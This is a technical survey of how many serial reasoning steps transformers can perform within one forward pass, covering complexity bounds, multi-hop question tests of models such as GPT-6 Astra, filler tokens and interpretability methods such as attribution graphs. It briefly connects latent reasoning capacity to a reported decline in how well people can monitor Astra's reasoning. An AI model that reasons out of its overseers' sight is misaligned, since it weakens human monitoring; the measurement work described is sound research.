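Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, point out that Liu and colleagues' scan needs different weights for each input length, omits residual connections and relies on unusual position codes. They designed a looped transformer without these drawbacks. It recognises any regular language, meaning any pattern that a finite automaton can check, and each doubling of the input adds one pass through a block of eight layers. If the weights may differ between layers, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n tokens. By this formula, suitable weights exist for 64 tokens with 32 layers and for 262,144 tokens with 80 layers. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which don't match the formula.)

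Merrill and Sabharwal proved a similar result for graph connectivity, the problem of whether a route leads from one point in a network to another. Following a long chain of if-then rules is a problem of this kind. In each round, the model checks whether two points are linked through a midpoint by two routes of half the length. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n points, so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion. The construction also needs n³ filler tokens, which is about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

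Extra width and a short chain of thought are both poor substitutes for these layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when each gate may take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are on. A fixed-depth transformer also stays in TC⁰ if it writes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, graph connectivity and some regular languages are outside this class.

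Transformers can do more with longer chains of thought, but it takes many tokens to replace a few layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k chain-of-thought tokens for k-hop induction unless it is very wide. For 16 hops, the choice is between six layers and one layer with at least 16 tokens.

To compare depth and width in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers to combine even permutations of five objects, up to 1,024 in a row. For each size of model, they took the best run and recorded how far into the series it stayed at least 95% accurate. With d for the number of layers, w for the width and n for the number of permutations, the results fit two equations:

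$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

The first equation applies to a fixed width of 512 and the second to a fixed depth of six layers. By these equations, a model with six layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 permutations. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while increasing the depth to 24 layers raises it to about 310. The first equation also gives about 16 layers for a hundred permutations, although a scan needs only seven. Trained models can therefore need many more layers than the best known construction.

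### Tasks that a fixed depth can solve

Some tasks need less than logarithmic depth. One layer is enough to work out whether a light is on after any number of toggles. Attention adds up the toggles, and the MLP converts the total into odd or even. One layer can also recall the latest value written to a memory by attending to the most recent write. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for the robot on a strip of any length. It uses an MLP that takes the maximum of several values.

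They also proved that every automaton that breaks down into counters and memory units has a solution whose depth doesn't grow with the number of inputs, although the network may have to be extremely wide. Rearrangements of three or four objects are automata of this kind, so the puzzle with eight permutations of three objects has a fixed-depth solution no matter how many instructions there are.

Permutations of five objects don't break down this way. Tracking them is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most researchers believe it is larger, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can track five objects through arbitrarily long inputs. A hundred permutations of five objects would then need much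 more depth than a hundred toggles, even though the number of steps is the same.

Some problems probably need more than logarithmic depth. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of evaluating a logic circuit described in the prompt. A transformer of logarithmic depth can't do this in general unless every efficient sequential computation has a fast parallel version, which most experts doubt.

The results that show a depth is sufficient are proved outright, while most of those that show it is necessary are conditional:

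| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers are enough for a finite automaton | none |
| ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough for k-hop induction | none |
| k-hop induction needs depth that grows like log k | one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, limited width |
| Five-object permutations need growing depth | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, polynomial width |
| Graph connectivity needs growing depth | follows from TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, polynomial width |
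| L layers reach at most (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 steps | Tian and colleagues' rules |

Another lower bound relies on an assumption about attention instead of the complexity conjecture. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a paper on video questions, uses Yao and colleagues' theorem that a transformer of fixed size must fail at some k-hop problems once k and the number of entities are large enough. The theorem assumes that attention does not depend on the query, but ordinary attention does.

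Anyone who cites a bound that depends on an unproven conjecture should check whether the conjecture is still open, because its status can change quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, a conjecture about arithmetic circuits that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs don't settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Even a proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would concern inputs that grow without limit, so it wouldn't show that a 32-layer model must fail at ten or a hundred steps.

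### What follows from a correct answer

A model that reliably solves 16-hop problems without writing anything down may have performed 16 dependent steps, but it could also have used repeated doubling, which needs only four rounds once the model has found the single hops. Correct answers to a k-step problem can therefore show only that the model used at least the depth the problem requires, which may be close to log₂ k or may not grow with k at all.

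Even the lower figure holds only if the model didn't look up the answer or rely on a statistical pattern. Experimenters can rule out lookup by drawing problems from a set far larger than the model could have seen in training. Liu and colleagues trained models on at most a few million series of 100 inputs, out of at least 10³⁰ possible ones. Their best runs used no more than 16 layers and exceeded 99% accuracy on all 19 automata they tried. Tian and colleagues instead tested their models on links that never occurred in training.

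Statistical shortcuts are harder to exclude, but they often fail when the test problems differ from the training problems. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the toggle task with toggles at half the positions. Accuracy fell when toggles became rarer or more common, and it fell sharply on inputs longer than those in training. A recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect. The transformers probably counted the toggles and had learned whether the total was odd or even only for familiar totals.

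Average accuracy can also mislead. The 46.1% that Tian and colleagues measured at four steps combines near-success on some orders of the facts with near-failure on the others, so it is not evidence of a weak general ability. A test of depth should therefore vary the order and report the results for each order separately.

Wrong answers may come from failed training rather than too few layers, as with Fan and colleagues' grid task. Training was so unstable in Liu and colleagues' experiments that they reported the best of 20 runs.

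Questions about real facts are harder to control than these artificial tasks, because the answer to a two-hop question may appear directly in the training text.

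## Counting steps from answers given without written reasoning

A tester who can only send questions to a model and read its answers can still estimate how many steps it completes without writing them down. This is useful for commercial models, whose weights and architecture are usually secret. The procedure has four parts:

1. Write chained problems of several lengths, such as questions with two, three and four hops.
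2. Tell the model to answer immediately, usually after a few solved examples in the same format.
3. Check that it produced no reasoning tokens.
4. Find the chain length at which accuracy falls to half.

The result counts steps in the task, but parallel methods like the scan can complete those steps in far fewer layers. A wrong answer doesn't show an upper limit on depth, because the model may not know one of the facts.

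The third part is harder with some models because they reason by default and users can't turn this off. GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting for reasoning, as the developer Simon Willison notes, so testers demand an immediate answer and check the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has no such setting either, so Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without this showing in the response.

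### Two and three hops

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions about real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Few texts would mention these two facts together, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt avoided phrases like "the 17th US president" because a model may treat them as another name for the person, which would turn two hops into one.

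| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. With it, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered more than half of two-hop questions but fewer than half of three-hop questions. GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. The three-hop scores of GPT-4 and Opus 4 are so close to the guessing rate that they are little evidence of three-hop reasoning. Every model scored at or near chance on four hops.

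The scores also depend on how well a model knows the facts. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, although the number of steps was the same.

Another experiment separated recalling several facts from using them in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of questions correctly when it had to add two facts, such as an atomic number and an age at death. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, it got 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can recall the two facts in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. These large drops are good evidence that the extra dependent step is much harder for these models than recalling a second fact.

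Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Greenblatt gave it a table of possible values for each hop and repeated the problem and the tables. It then answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This suggests that the model is limited more by retrieving facts from its weights than by following the links between them.

### What filler tokens add

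*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, scored the same on common benchmarks with and without filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition maths problems from 45% to 51%, and that repeating the question several times worked about as well. The instructions about the filler don't seem to explain the gain, because accuracy was still 51% when the prompt called the filler numbers distractors.

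*Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* explains that filler can't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps in an ordinary transformer. Adding three hundred dots lets the model compute at three hundred more positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

Filler can still increase the number of steps a model completes, as a reply to that post points out. Suppose a model has 30 layers and a single position needs at least 12 of them for each hop, so only two hops fit. If several filler positions share the work and reduce each hop to 10 layers, three hops fit, although the longest path is still 30 layers.

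A model could also start later steps before earlier ones finish. While one position retrieves Tesla's age at death, others could look up the elements for several likely ages, so that the model then only has to select the right one. This replaces part of a serial chain with parallel work, most of which the model does not use.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what happens at the filler positions. On one task, a system of equations in which each value depends on the one before, filler raised the accuracy of the open model DeepSeek V3 from 31% to 61%. Using the logit lens, they found the intermediate values spread across the dots, in the same order of depth as without filler. One would expect this if filler adds room for computation without changing its order.

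They also replaced the keys and values stored at the dots with those from a question that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the other question's answer. At least some answers therefore depend on what the model computes at the dots.

However, higher accuracy with filler isn't always a sign of extra computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) prevented the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, so those positions had no access to the numbers in multiplication problems. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler on these problems when given no solved examples. They suggest the filler may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the positions of other tokens.

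The benefit also varies widely between models. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with a count from 1 to 100. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 percentage points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either.

### Two chains at one position

If layers limit only the length of a chain, a model with spare capacity should be able to work on two chains at once. An experiment with GPT-3.5 tested this at the single token position where the model gives its answer. The experimenters fine-tuned the model to apply a permutation repeatedly, computing, for example, f(f(f(3))) for a function f listed in the prompt. It managed up to six applications, though its accuracy fell as the number of applications grew. They then asked for the sum of two such results from different functions. GPT-3.5 solved nearly every problem with one application of each function, but it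 failed with two of each, even on much smaller permutations.

Arithmetic gave a similar result. The model could carry out one chain of up to five additions and multiplications. With two chains, it managed three operations in one chain and one in the other, so its total number of steps didn't increase.

This is weak evidence of a limit on parallel work. Adding the two results is a further step, and the model may have failed to learn the task for other reasons. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and critics of the experiment suspected that the service changes only a small part of the model.

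Newer models can recall several facts for one answer, as questions about the sum of two facts show, but they don't have to recall them all at the last position. A model that reads a list of capitals can look up each country as it reads the city's name. If the question then asks for the country of the second city, the model has already done most of the computation. A discussion of *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning* uses this example and contrasts it with asking a model to list capitals "in your head" and give the 23rd, where the model can't prepare the answers while it reads.

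A lower bound on depth remains valid even if some of the work happens at earlier tokens, because the chain of dependent steps must still pass through the layers in order. But in that case the last position may have done very little of the work.

### Astra and the Danube

Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Each model answered 22 of the prompts 20 times and the other two 50 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

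Four of the questions end the same way. The model has to identify the inventor a city's international airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the city, Belgrade, and each harder version adds one link at the start of the chain.

| Starting point | Links | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
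| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm given as Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

On this series, Astra's accuracy falls below 50% between five and six links, and Sol's is already below 50% at three. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, the limit is four to five hops for Astra and two to three for Sol. The hop counts on the post's charts may be one too low.

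Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop from 62% to 20% at the last step, because Einstein's birthplace is well known. The extra dependent step therefore probably matters. The difference between 70% and 62% is within sampling error.

A model could also guess the airport's name in this series without working out the city, because few international airports are named after inventors. If Astra relied only on this guess, its accuracy shouldn't fall as the route to the city gets longer. Even if accuracy does fall, some of its correct answers may still be guesses. Testers could check for guessing with questions that keep the same wording but start from a different place and lead to a different answer.

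Chain length doesn't predict accuracy well across topics. Astra was right every time on a question about a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a grain. It was also right every time on a longer version that identified the grain only through a country's national drink, and the country only through its flag. Sol scored 0% and 5% on the two versions. Repeated sampling measures how reliably a model answers one question, so 20 correct answers to the longer version are not 20 separate pieces of evidence about chains of that length.

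### Random programs

Baert built LatentMathBench to test much longer chains. Each problem is a program that updates a few variables with lines such as "b = b - d", and the model must give the final value of one variable without writing anything else. The programs are randomly generated, so the model can't have memorised the answers. After each line, the prompt also contains a short unfinished comment about the variable's new value, which gives the model extra positions at which to compute.

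Astra's accuracy fell to half at about four times as many steps as that of Sol, the next best of the OpenAI models, and seven times as many as GPT-4's. Baert then noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long, simple programs without doing every step. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, so a model can sometimes guess the final result without computing the intermediate ones.

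Baert therefore made two new versions, one with only swaps and another with addition, subtraction and bitwise xor (an operation on the binary digits of two numbers). These operations can produce any value, so the most obvious tricks don't work. All the models scored lower, but Astra still managed chains about three times as long as the other models did.

The new versions don't rule out parallel methods. A model can combine swaps in pairs, as in the puzzle with A, B and C, and would need fewer than two extra rounds of pairing to handle a chain three times as long. Steps are harder to combine in advance in the version that mixes addition with xor, and Baert considers its single-variable form the best test of serial calculation.

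Astra handles far longer chains on LatentMathBench than on Subramani's questions, and the order of the steps may be one reason. LatentMathBench programs list their steps in the order the model must perform them, so it can start work while reading. In the Danube series, the first fact the model needs comes at the end of the question. Another possible reason is that LatentMathBench requires no rare facts.

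### Time horizons

Time horizons use the time people take to do a task as a measure of its difficulty. Researchers fit a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and report the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The first such estimate for answers without written reasoning seems to be Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025). It gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems and found that horizons had doubled every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's estimates of how long a typical participant in a mathematics competition would need.

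OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol on competition maths. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a second estimate, based on 37 benchmarks that also cover puzzles, coding and general reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, leaving too few hard tasks to fit a reliable curve. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours on the 31 benchmarks with short answers. It fell to about 19 minutes when the testers added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, and to 9.2 minutes when they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied. Their overall estimate is between 8 minutes and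 an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The increase is clear, but the estimate for Astra depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks.

These figures are for GPT-6 Astra, not the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The time a person needs to solve a problem is also a poor guide to how many dependent steps it requires. A problem may take someone half an hour because it involves many separate cases, which a model can examine in parallel. Subramani estimates that the questions Astra gets wrong would take people who know the relevant facts under two minutes to answer. A model can therefore have a 30-minute time horizon on maths and still fail a two-minute question in which each step depends on the one before.

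### Competing explanations for Astra's results

Contamination could explain part of the maths result, but it can't explain Astra's lead on randomly generated programs. Subramani initially suspected contamination but largely dropped the idea after Astra did well on newly invented questions.

OpenAI staff attribute Astra's performance without written reasoning to general capability. Pachocki wrote that improved pre-training makes models much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. Tomek Korbak, another OpenAI researcher, attributed the related decline in how well people can monitor Astra to a "jump in intelligence" rather than to changes in the architecture. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes both but argues that capability is not the whole explanation. Its author would have expected general ability alone to give Astra a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes.

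Subramani objects that calling the model "more intelligent" doesn't explain how it completes more steps, and suggests that the loops Astra reportedly has might. In an ordinary transformer, the order in which facts are stored matters. To work out when Obama's wife was born, the model must identify her in an earlier layer than the one that supplies her birth date. If the birth date is available only in an earlier layer, the model can't retrieve it after identifying her. A second pass through the same layers gives it another chance. A loop could therefore help much more than its added depth suggests, and Astra's results would be compatible with OpenAI's statement that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

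Shared storage between passes would have a larger effect, because the available depth would grow with the length of the prompt. Astra's lead on LatentMathBench fits this, but Baert says the result doesn't prove anything by itself. An ordinary transformer could also improve this much by storing facts at several depths, completing each hop in fewer layers, or combining more steps in parallel.

Without knowing Astra's architecture, outsiders can't convert its chain lengths into a share of its available depth or tell these explanations apart. If Astra has loops, OpenAI could test their effect by comparing versions that differ only in the number of passes.

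## Path lengths through attention heads and MLPs

Researchers who have a model's weights can trace how information moves through it. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information can pass through a layer or bypass it. A path is one route from input to output through particular attention heads and MLPs, and its length is the number of these components on the route. A model's reliance on short paths often doesn't mean that its used depth is far below its number of layers, because a short path can depend on long computations that its length doesn't count.

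### Expanding and counting paths

In a network of three blocks, $f$, $g$ and $h$, each block adds its output to the residual stream. For an input $x$, the stream is $u = x + f(x)$ after the first block, $v = u + g(u)$ after the second, and $v + h(v)$ after the third.

If the blocks were linear, each one would give the same result for a sum as for its parts added up afterwards. The output would then split into eight terms:

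$$x + f(x) + g(x) + h(x) + g(f(x)) + h(f(x)) + h(g(x)) + h(g(f(x)))$$

These are the input itself, three terms that pass through one block, three that pass through two, and one that passes through all three. Each additional block doubles the number of paths.

Real blocks are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two earlier layers each contribute 0.6. The neuron outputs 0.2, but it would output 0 with either contribution alone. There is no correct way to divide the 0.2 between the two paths.

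Attention heads are easier to handle. How much a head attends to each position depends on its input in a nonlinear way, but once these attention weights are fixed, the head only moves vectors between positions and multiplies them by a matrix. A transformer without MLPs therefore splits exactly into paths. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, counted them. At each of $L$ layers, a path goes through one of $H$ heads or bypasses the layer, so the number of paths through $k$ heads is

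$$N_k = \binom{L}{k} H^k$$

The total is $(H+1)^L$ and the mean length is $LH/(H+1)$. Twelve layers of twelve heads give about 23 trillion paths with a mean length of 11.1:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths | Share of all paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | almost none |
| 1 | 144 | almost none |
| 2 | 9,504 | almost none |
| 11 | 8.9 trillion | 38% |
| 12 | 8.9 trillion | 38% |

We can learn very little from the mean about what the model does, because training doesn't change it and it depends on how the designers divided attention into heads. With one large head per layer, it would fall from 11.1 to 6. The count also weights every path equally, even if most of the long ones contribute almost nothing to the output.

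### Gradients in a 110-layer image network

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) counted paths and weighted them by influence in image classifiers that have the same kind of residual connections as transformers. Their main example had 110 layers, grouped into 54 blocks, and classified small images into ten categories.

Deleting any single block from the trained network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect from the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a 15-layer network without bypasses, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. When Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks, the error rose gradually as the order became more scrambled. They concluded that the paths don't depend strongly on each other.

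Deleting blocks mainly removes long paths. Deleting one of the 54 blocks leaves 81% of the ten-block paths but only 7% of the fifty-block paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves about a third of the five-block paths, but only one in 2,800 of the paths through 27 blocks, the average length. With ten blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for an intact network.

To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured gradients:

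1. Run a batch of images forward through the whole network.
2. Choose $k$ blocks at random. On the way back, send the gradient through those blocks and through the bypass everywhere else.
3. Record the size of the gradient that arrives at the input, and repeat this 1,000 times for each $k$.
4. Multiply the average size by the number of paths of length $k$.

The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers) long, although these make up only 0.45% of all paths.

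Veit and colleagues then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch, so the average path had 11.5 blocks. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, not a significant difference. This is good evidence that the longest paths weren't necessary for training.

The 110-layer network could still have had a used depth of more than 34 layers. A path that enters only block 50 has a length of one, but the input to block 50 depends on the 49 blocks before it, and the gradient along the path is calculated from that input. Even in the retrained network, each image went through 23 blocks in a row during training. Multiplying the average gradient size by the number of paths also ignores that gradients from different paths may cancel out.

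Another weakness is that gradients describe only the effect of very small changes. Elhage and colleagues give the example of an induction head that already attends to the right token with near certainty. Slightly changing that token's key barely changes the head's attention, so a gradient method gives little credit to the token before it, even though that earlier token is the reason the head attends there.

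Two papers interpreted the work of Veit and colleagues differently. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) describes a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block. It had as many parameters as a 110-layer network and nearly the same error (6.42% against 6.37%). An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.37%. This suggests that the task requires little depth, though a deep network trained on it may still use many more steps. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) accepts the comparison with ensembles but argues that the ensemble is dynamic and that the networks keep the advantage of depth.

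### Testing attention paths on their own

Dong and colleagues found a reason why long attention paths might carry little information. In a network that consists only of attention, without bypasses or MLPs, the vectors at different positions quickly become identical. Each head averages over positions, and the more alike the positions already are, the more alike the averages become. If $r_\ell$ measures how much the positions still differ after layer $\ell$, then

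$$r_\ell \le c \, r_{\ell-1}^3$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the weights. With $c = 1$, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. Bypasses can prevent this collapse, since they let some of the original differences through unchanged.

To test whether trained transformers rely on short paths, Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models with two or three heads per layer. One model memorised random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences, one sorted eight letters, and one decided which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the group. After training, they picked random sets of paths, all of the same length, added up those paths' outputs, and made predictions from that sum alone.

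Paths through one head were more than 80% accurate on memorisation, 60% on sorting and 65% on the boundary task. Longer paths did little better than guessing. Dong and colleagues concluded that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths.

This conclusion goes further than the test supports. A long path's output may be useless alone but valuable as a correction to the rest of the sum. More importantly, a path's length doesn't include the steps needed to compute its attention weights. In the full model, the weights of a head in layer 6 depend on everything the first five layers computed. A path through that head alone counts as one step, even if the model needed all six layers to compute where the head attends.

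### Removing paths by the number of heads

Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of each length reduce a model's loss, the error in its predictions. Their model had two attention layers and no MLPs, so a path could go through zero, one or two heads. Ordinary ablation can't separate the one-head paths from the two-head paths, because a second-layer head produces a single output that mixes them. Elhage and colleagues solved this by running the model several times:

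1. Run it normally and save all the attention weights. Use these saved weights in every later run.
2. Run it again. Save the output of each head, but add zero to the residual stream in its place.
3. Run it again. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in run 2.
4. Run it again, this time adding the outputs saved in run 3.

In the table, $x$ is the input, $a$ stands for all the first-layer heads together and $b$ for all the second-layer heads.

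| Run | First layer adds | Second layer adds | Paths that reach the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no heads |
| 3 | $a(x)$ | $b(x)$ | at most one head |
| 4 | $a(x)$ | $b(x + a(x))$ | at most two heads |

The drop in loss from run 2 to run 3 is the contribution of the one-head paths, and the drop from run 3 to run 4 is the contribution of the two-head paths. In deeper models, each further run allows paths through one more head.

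The two-head paths made little difference, so to understand this model, Elhage and colleagues decided to focus on the direct path and on individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

But the same model contains induction heads, which use the output of a first-layer head to determine where they attend. The attention weights saved in run 1 already include that head's effect, so the test counts the circuit as a one-head path. The test can detect only chains in which one head passes on content that another head has moved. Elhage and colleagues point this out and say that variants of the procedure could isolate chains in which one head affects where another attends.

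They also expect two-head paths to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. The model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 66 times as many two-head paths as one-head paths.

### Path lengths in attribution graphs

Most transformers have MLPs, which don't split into paths. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by training a substitute for the MLPs made of features, units that are inactive most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. In their preferred version, a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

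For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of normalisation at the values from the original run. Each feature's input then becomes a sum of contributions from tokens and earlier features, plus errors where the substitute fails to match the original. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

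$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the input of $t$. The number $w_{s \to t}$ covers every route between the two features that avoids other features, including routes through attention heads. Path length in these graphs is therefore a count of edges between features, and one edge can pass through several heads.

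Ameisen and colleagues compare paths of different lengths by taking the absolute values of the edge weights and scaling them so that the weights into each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, $M^k$ gives the influence of all paths with $k$ edges. Suppose 40% of the influence on an output comes directly from a token and 60% comes through one feature, which only that token activates. The average path length is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, although the longest path has two edges.

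The average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer features and 3.7 with features that write only to their own layer. The underlying model was the same, so the measured length depends at least partly on the substitute model.

Repeated amplification explains some of the difference. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with single-layer features had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The graph with cross-layer features replaced them all with features in layer 1. The original path mostly strengthened a value the model already had, so it would be a mistake to count it as seven steps of reasoning.

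Cross-layer features can also hide real steps. In the single-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other, but none of this appeared in the cross-layer graph. Suppose a model computes B from A in layer 5 and C from B in layer 12. A cross-layer feature that detects A could write both B and C, and the graph would show no edge from B to C. The substitute is trained to match the MLP outputs with few active features, which doesn't directly favor keeping the intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect match wouldn't guarantee the same mechanism.

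Error nodes shorten the paths that researchers can trace, because they have no incoming edges and a path traced back to one stops there. Researchers could trace 61% of the influence back to the prompt's tokens with cross-layer features and 37% with single-layer ones. The average path length covers only this traceable influence.

Holding attention fixed causes the same problem as in the two-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The graph had edges straight from "Sally" to the output, but it didn't show what made the model attend to "Sally".

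Because these errors go in both directions, the average path length in an attribution graph is neither an upper nor a lower bound on used depth.

Circuit size doesn't provide a bound either, because twenty components could form a single chain or all work in parallel. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) look for the part of a model, at a given size, that best reproduces the model's full output. They found that a small part, mostly components in early layers, can reproduce the probabilities of the most likely tokens. If all of those components were in the first ten layers, ten layers would be enough for those predictions, but the finding that most are in early layers doesn't establish this.

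### Separating chains from parallel routes

Interventions can show whether the edges in a graph correspond to causes in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues asked a small 18-layer model which sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph had one route from the words "plays" and "sport" to features for sports in general, and another from Jordan's name to features for basketball. Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group. The two routes therefore work largely in parallel, so adding their lengths would overstate the depth.

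Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two parallel routes, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. The last-digit route is a chain in which features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for that combination, which then activates features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the 6 weakened every later step on this route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

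A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold, so it needs at least one intermediate step to detect a sum in general. The combination feature provides that step. Suppose a single feature had to detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four numbers contribute in both cases. If it were active for both correct sums, it would also be active for at least one wrong one.

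*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, gives the best-known example of a chain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer therefore depends on the intermediate state, which is strong evidence for two hops.

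The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas, perhaps because the two cities often appear together in text. The California experiment shows that the route through the state can override the direct one, but not that the direct route would have been too weak to produce "Austin" by itself.

Intervening on an edge can separate the two routes, whereas replacing the Dallas features everywhere would change both. A researcher could change only the direct input from the Dallas features to the output, for example to what it would be for Oakland, and leave the Texas features as they were. The reverse test would block only the outputs of the Texas features. If the model still answered "Austin", the direct route would be enough, and the chain through Texas would no longer establish that the answer needs two hops. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes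 a similar separation in a two-layer model, where the induction heads can receive a different text than the rest of the network does.

Such tests are more reliable for short chains than for long ones. Ameisen and colleagues ranked pairs of features by their influence in the graphs and by the effect of ablating the earlier feature in the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made matching changes to the original model and its substitute. The effects were similar in direction one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Their intervention experiments also kept the attention weights fixed, so these couldn't detect a step that works by changing where a head attends.

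## Skipping layers and scoring effective depth

Researchers can also look for dependencies by skipping or moving whole layers. They then recompute everything later in the pass, including the attention weights, so these experiments can detect steps that work by changing where a head attends. If a later layer needs an earlier one's output, running them out of order must worsen the model's output.

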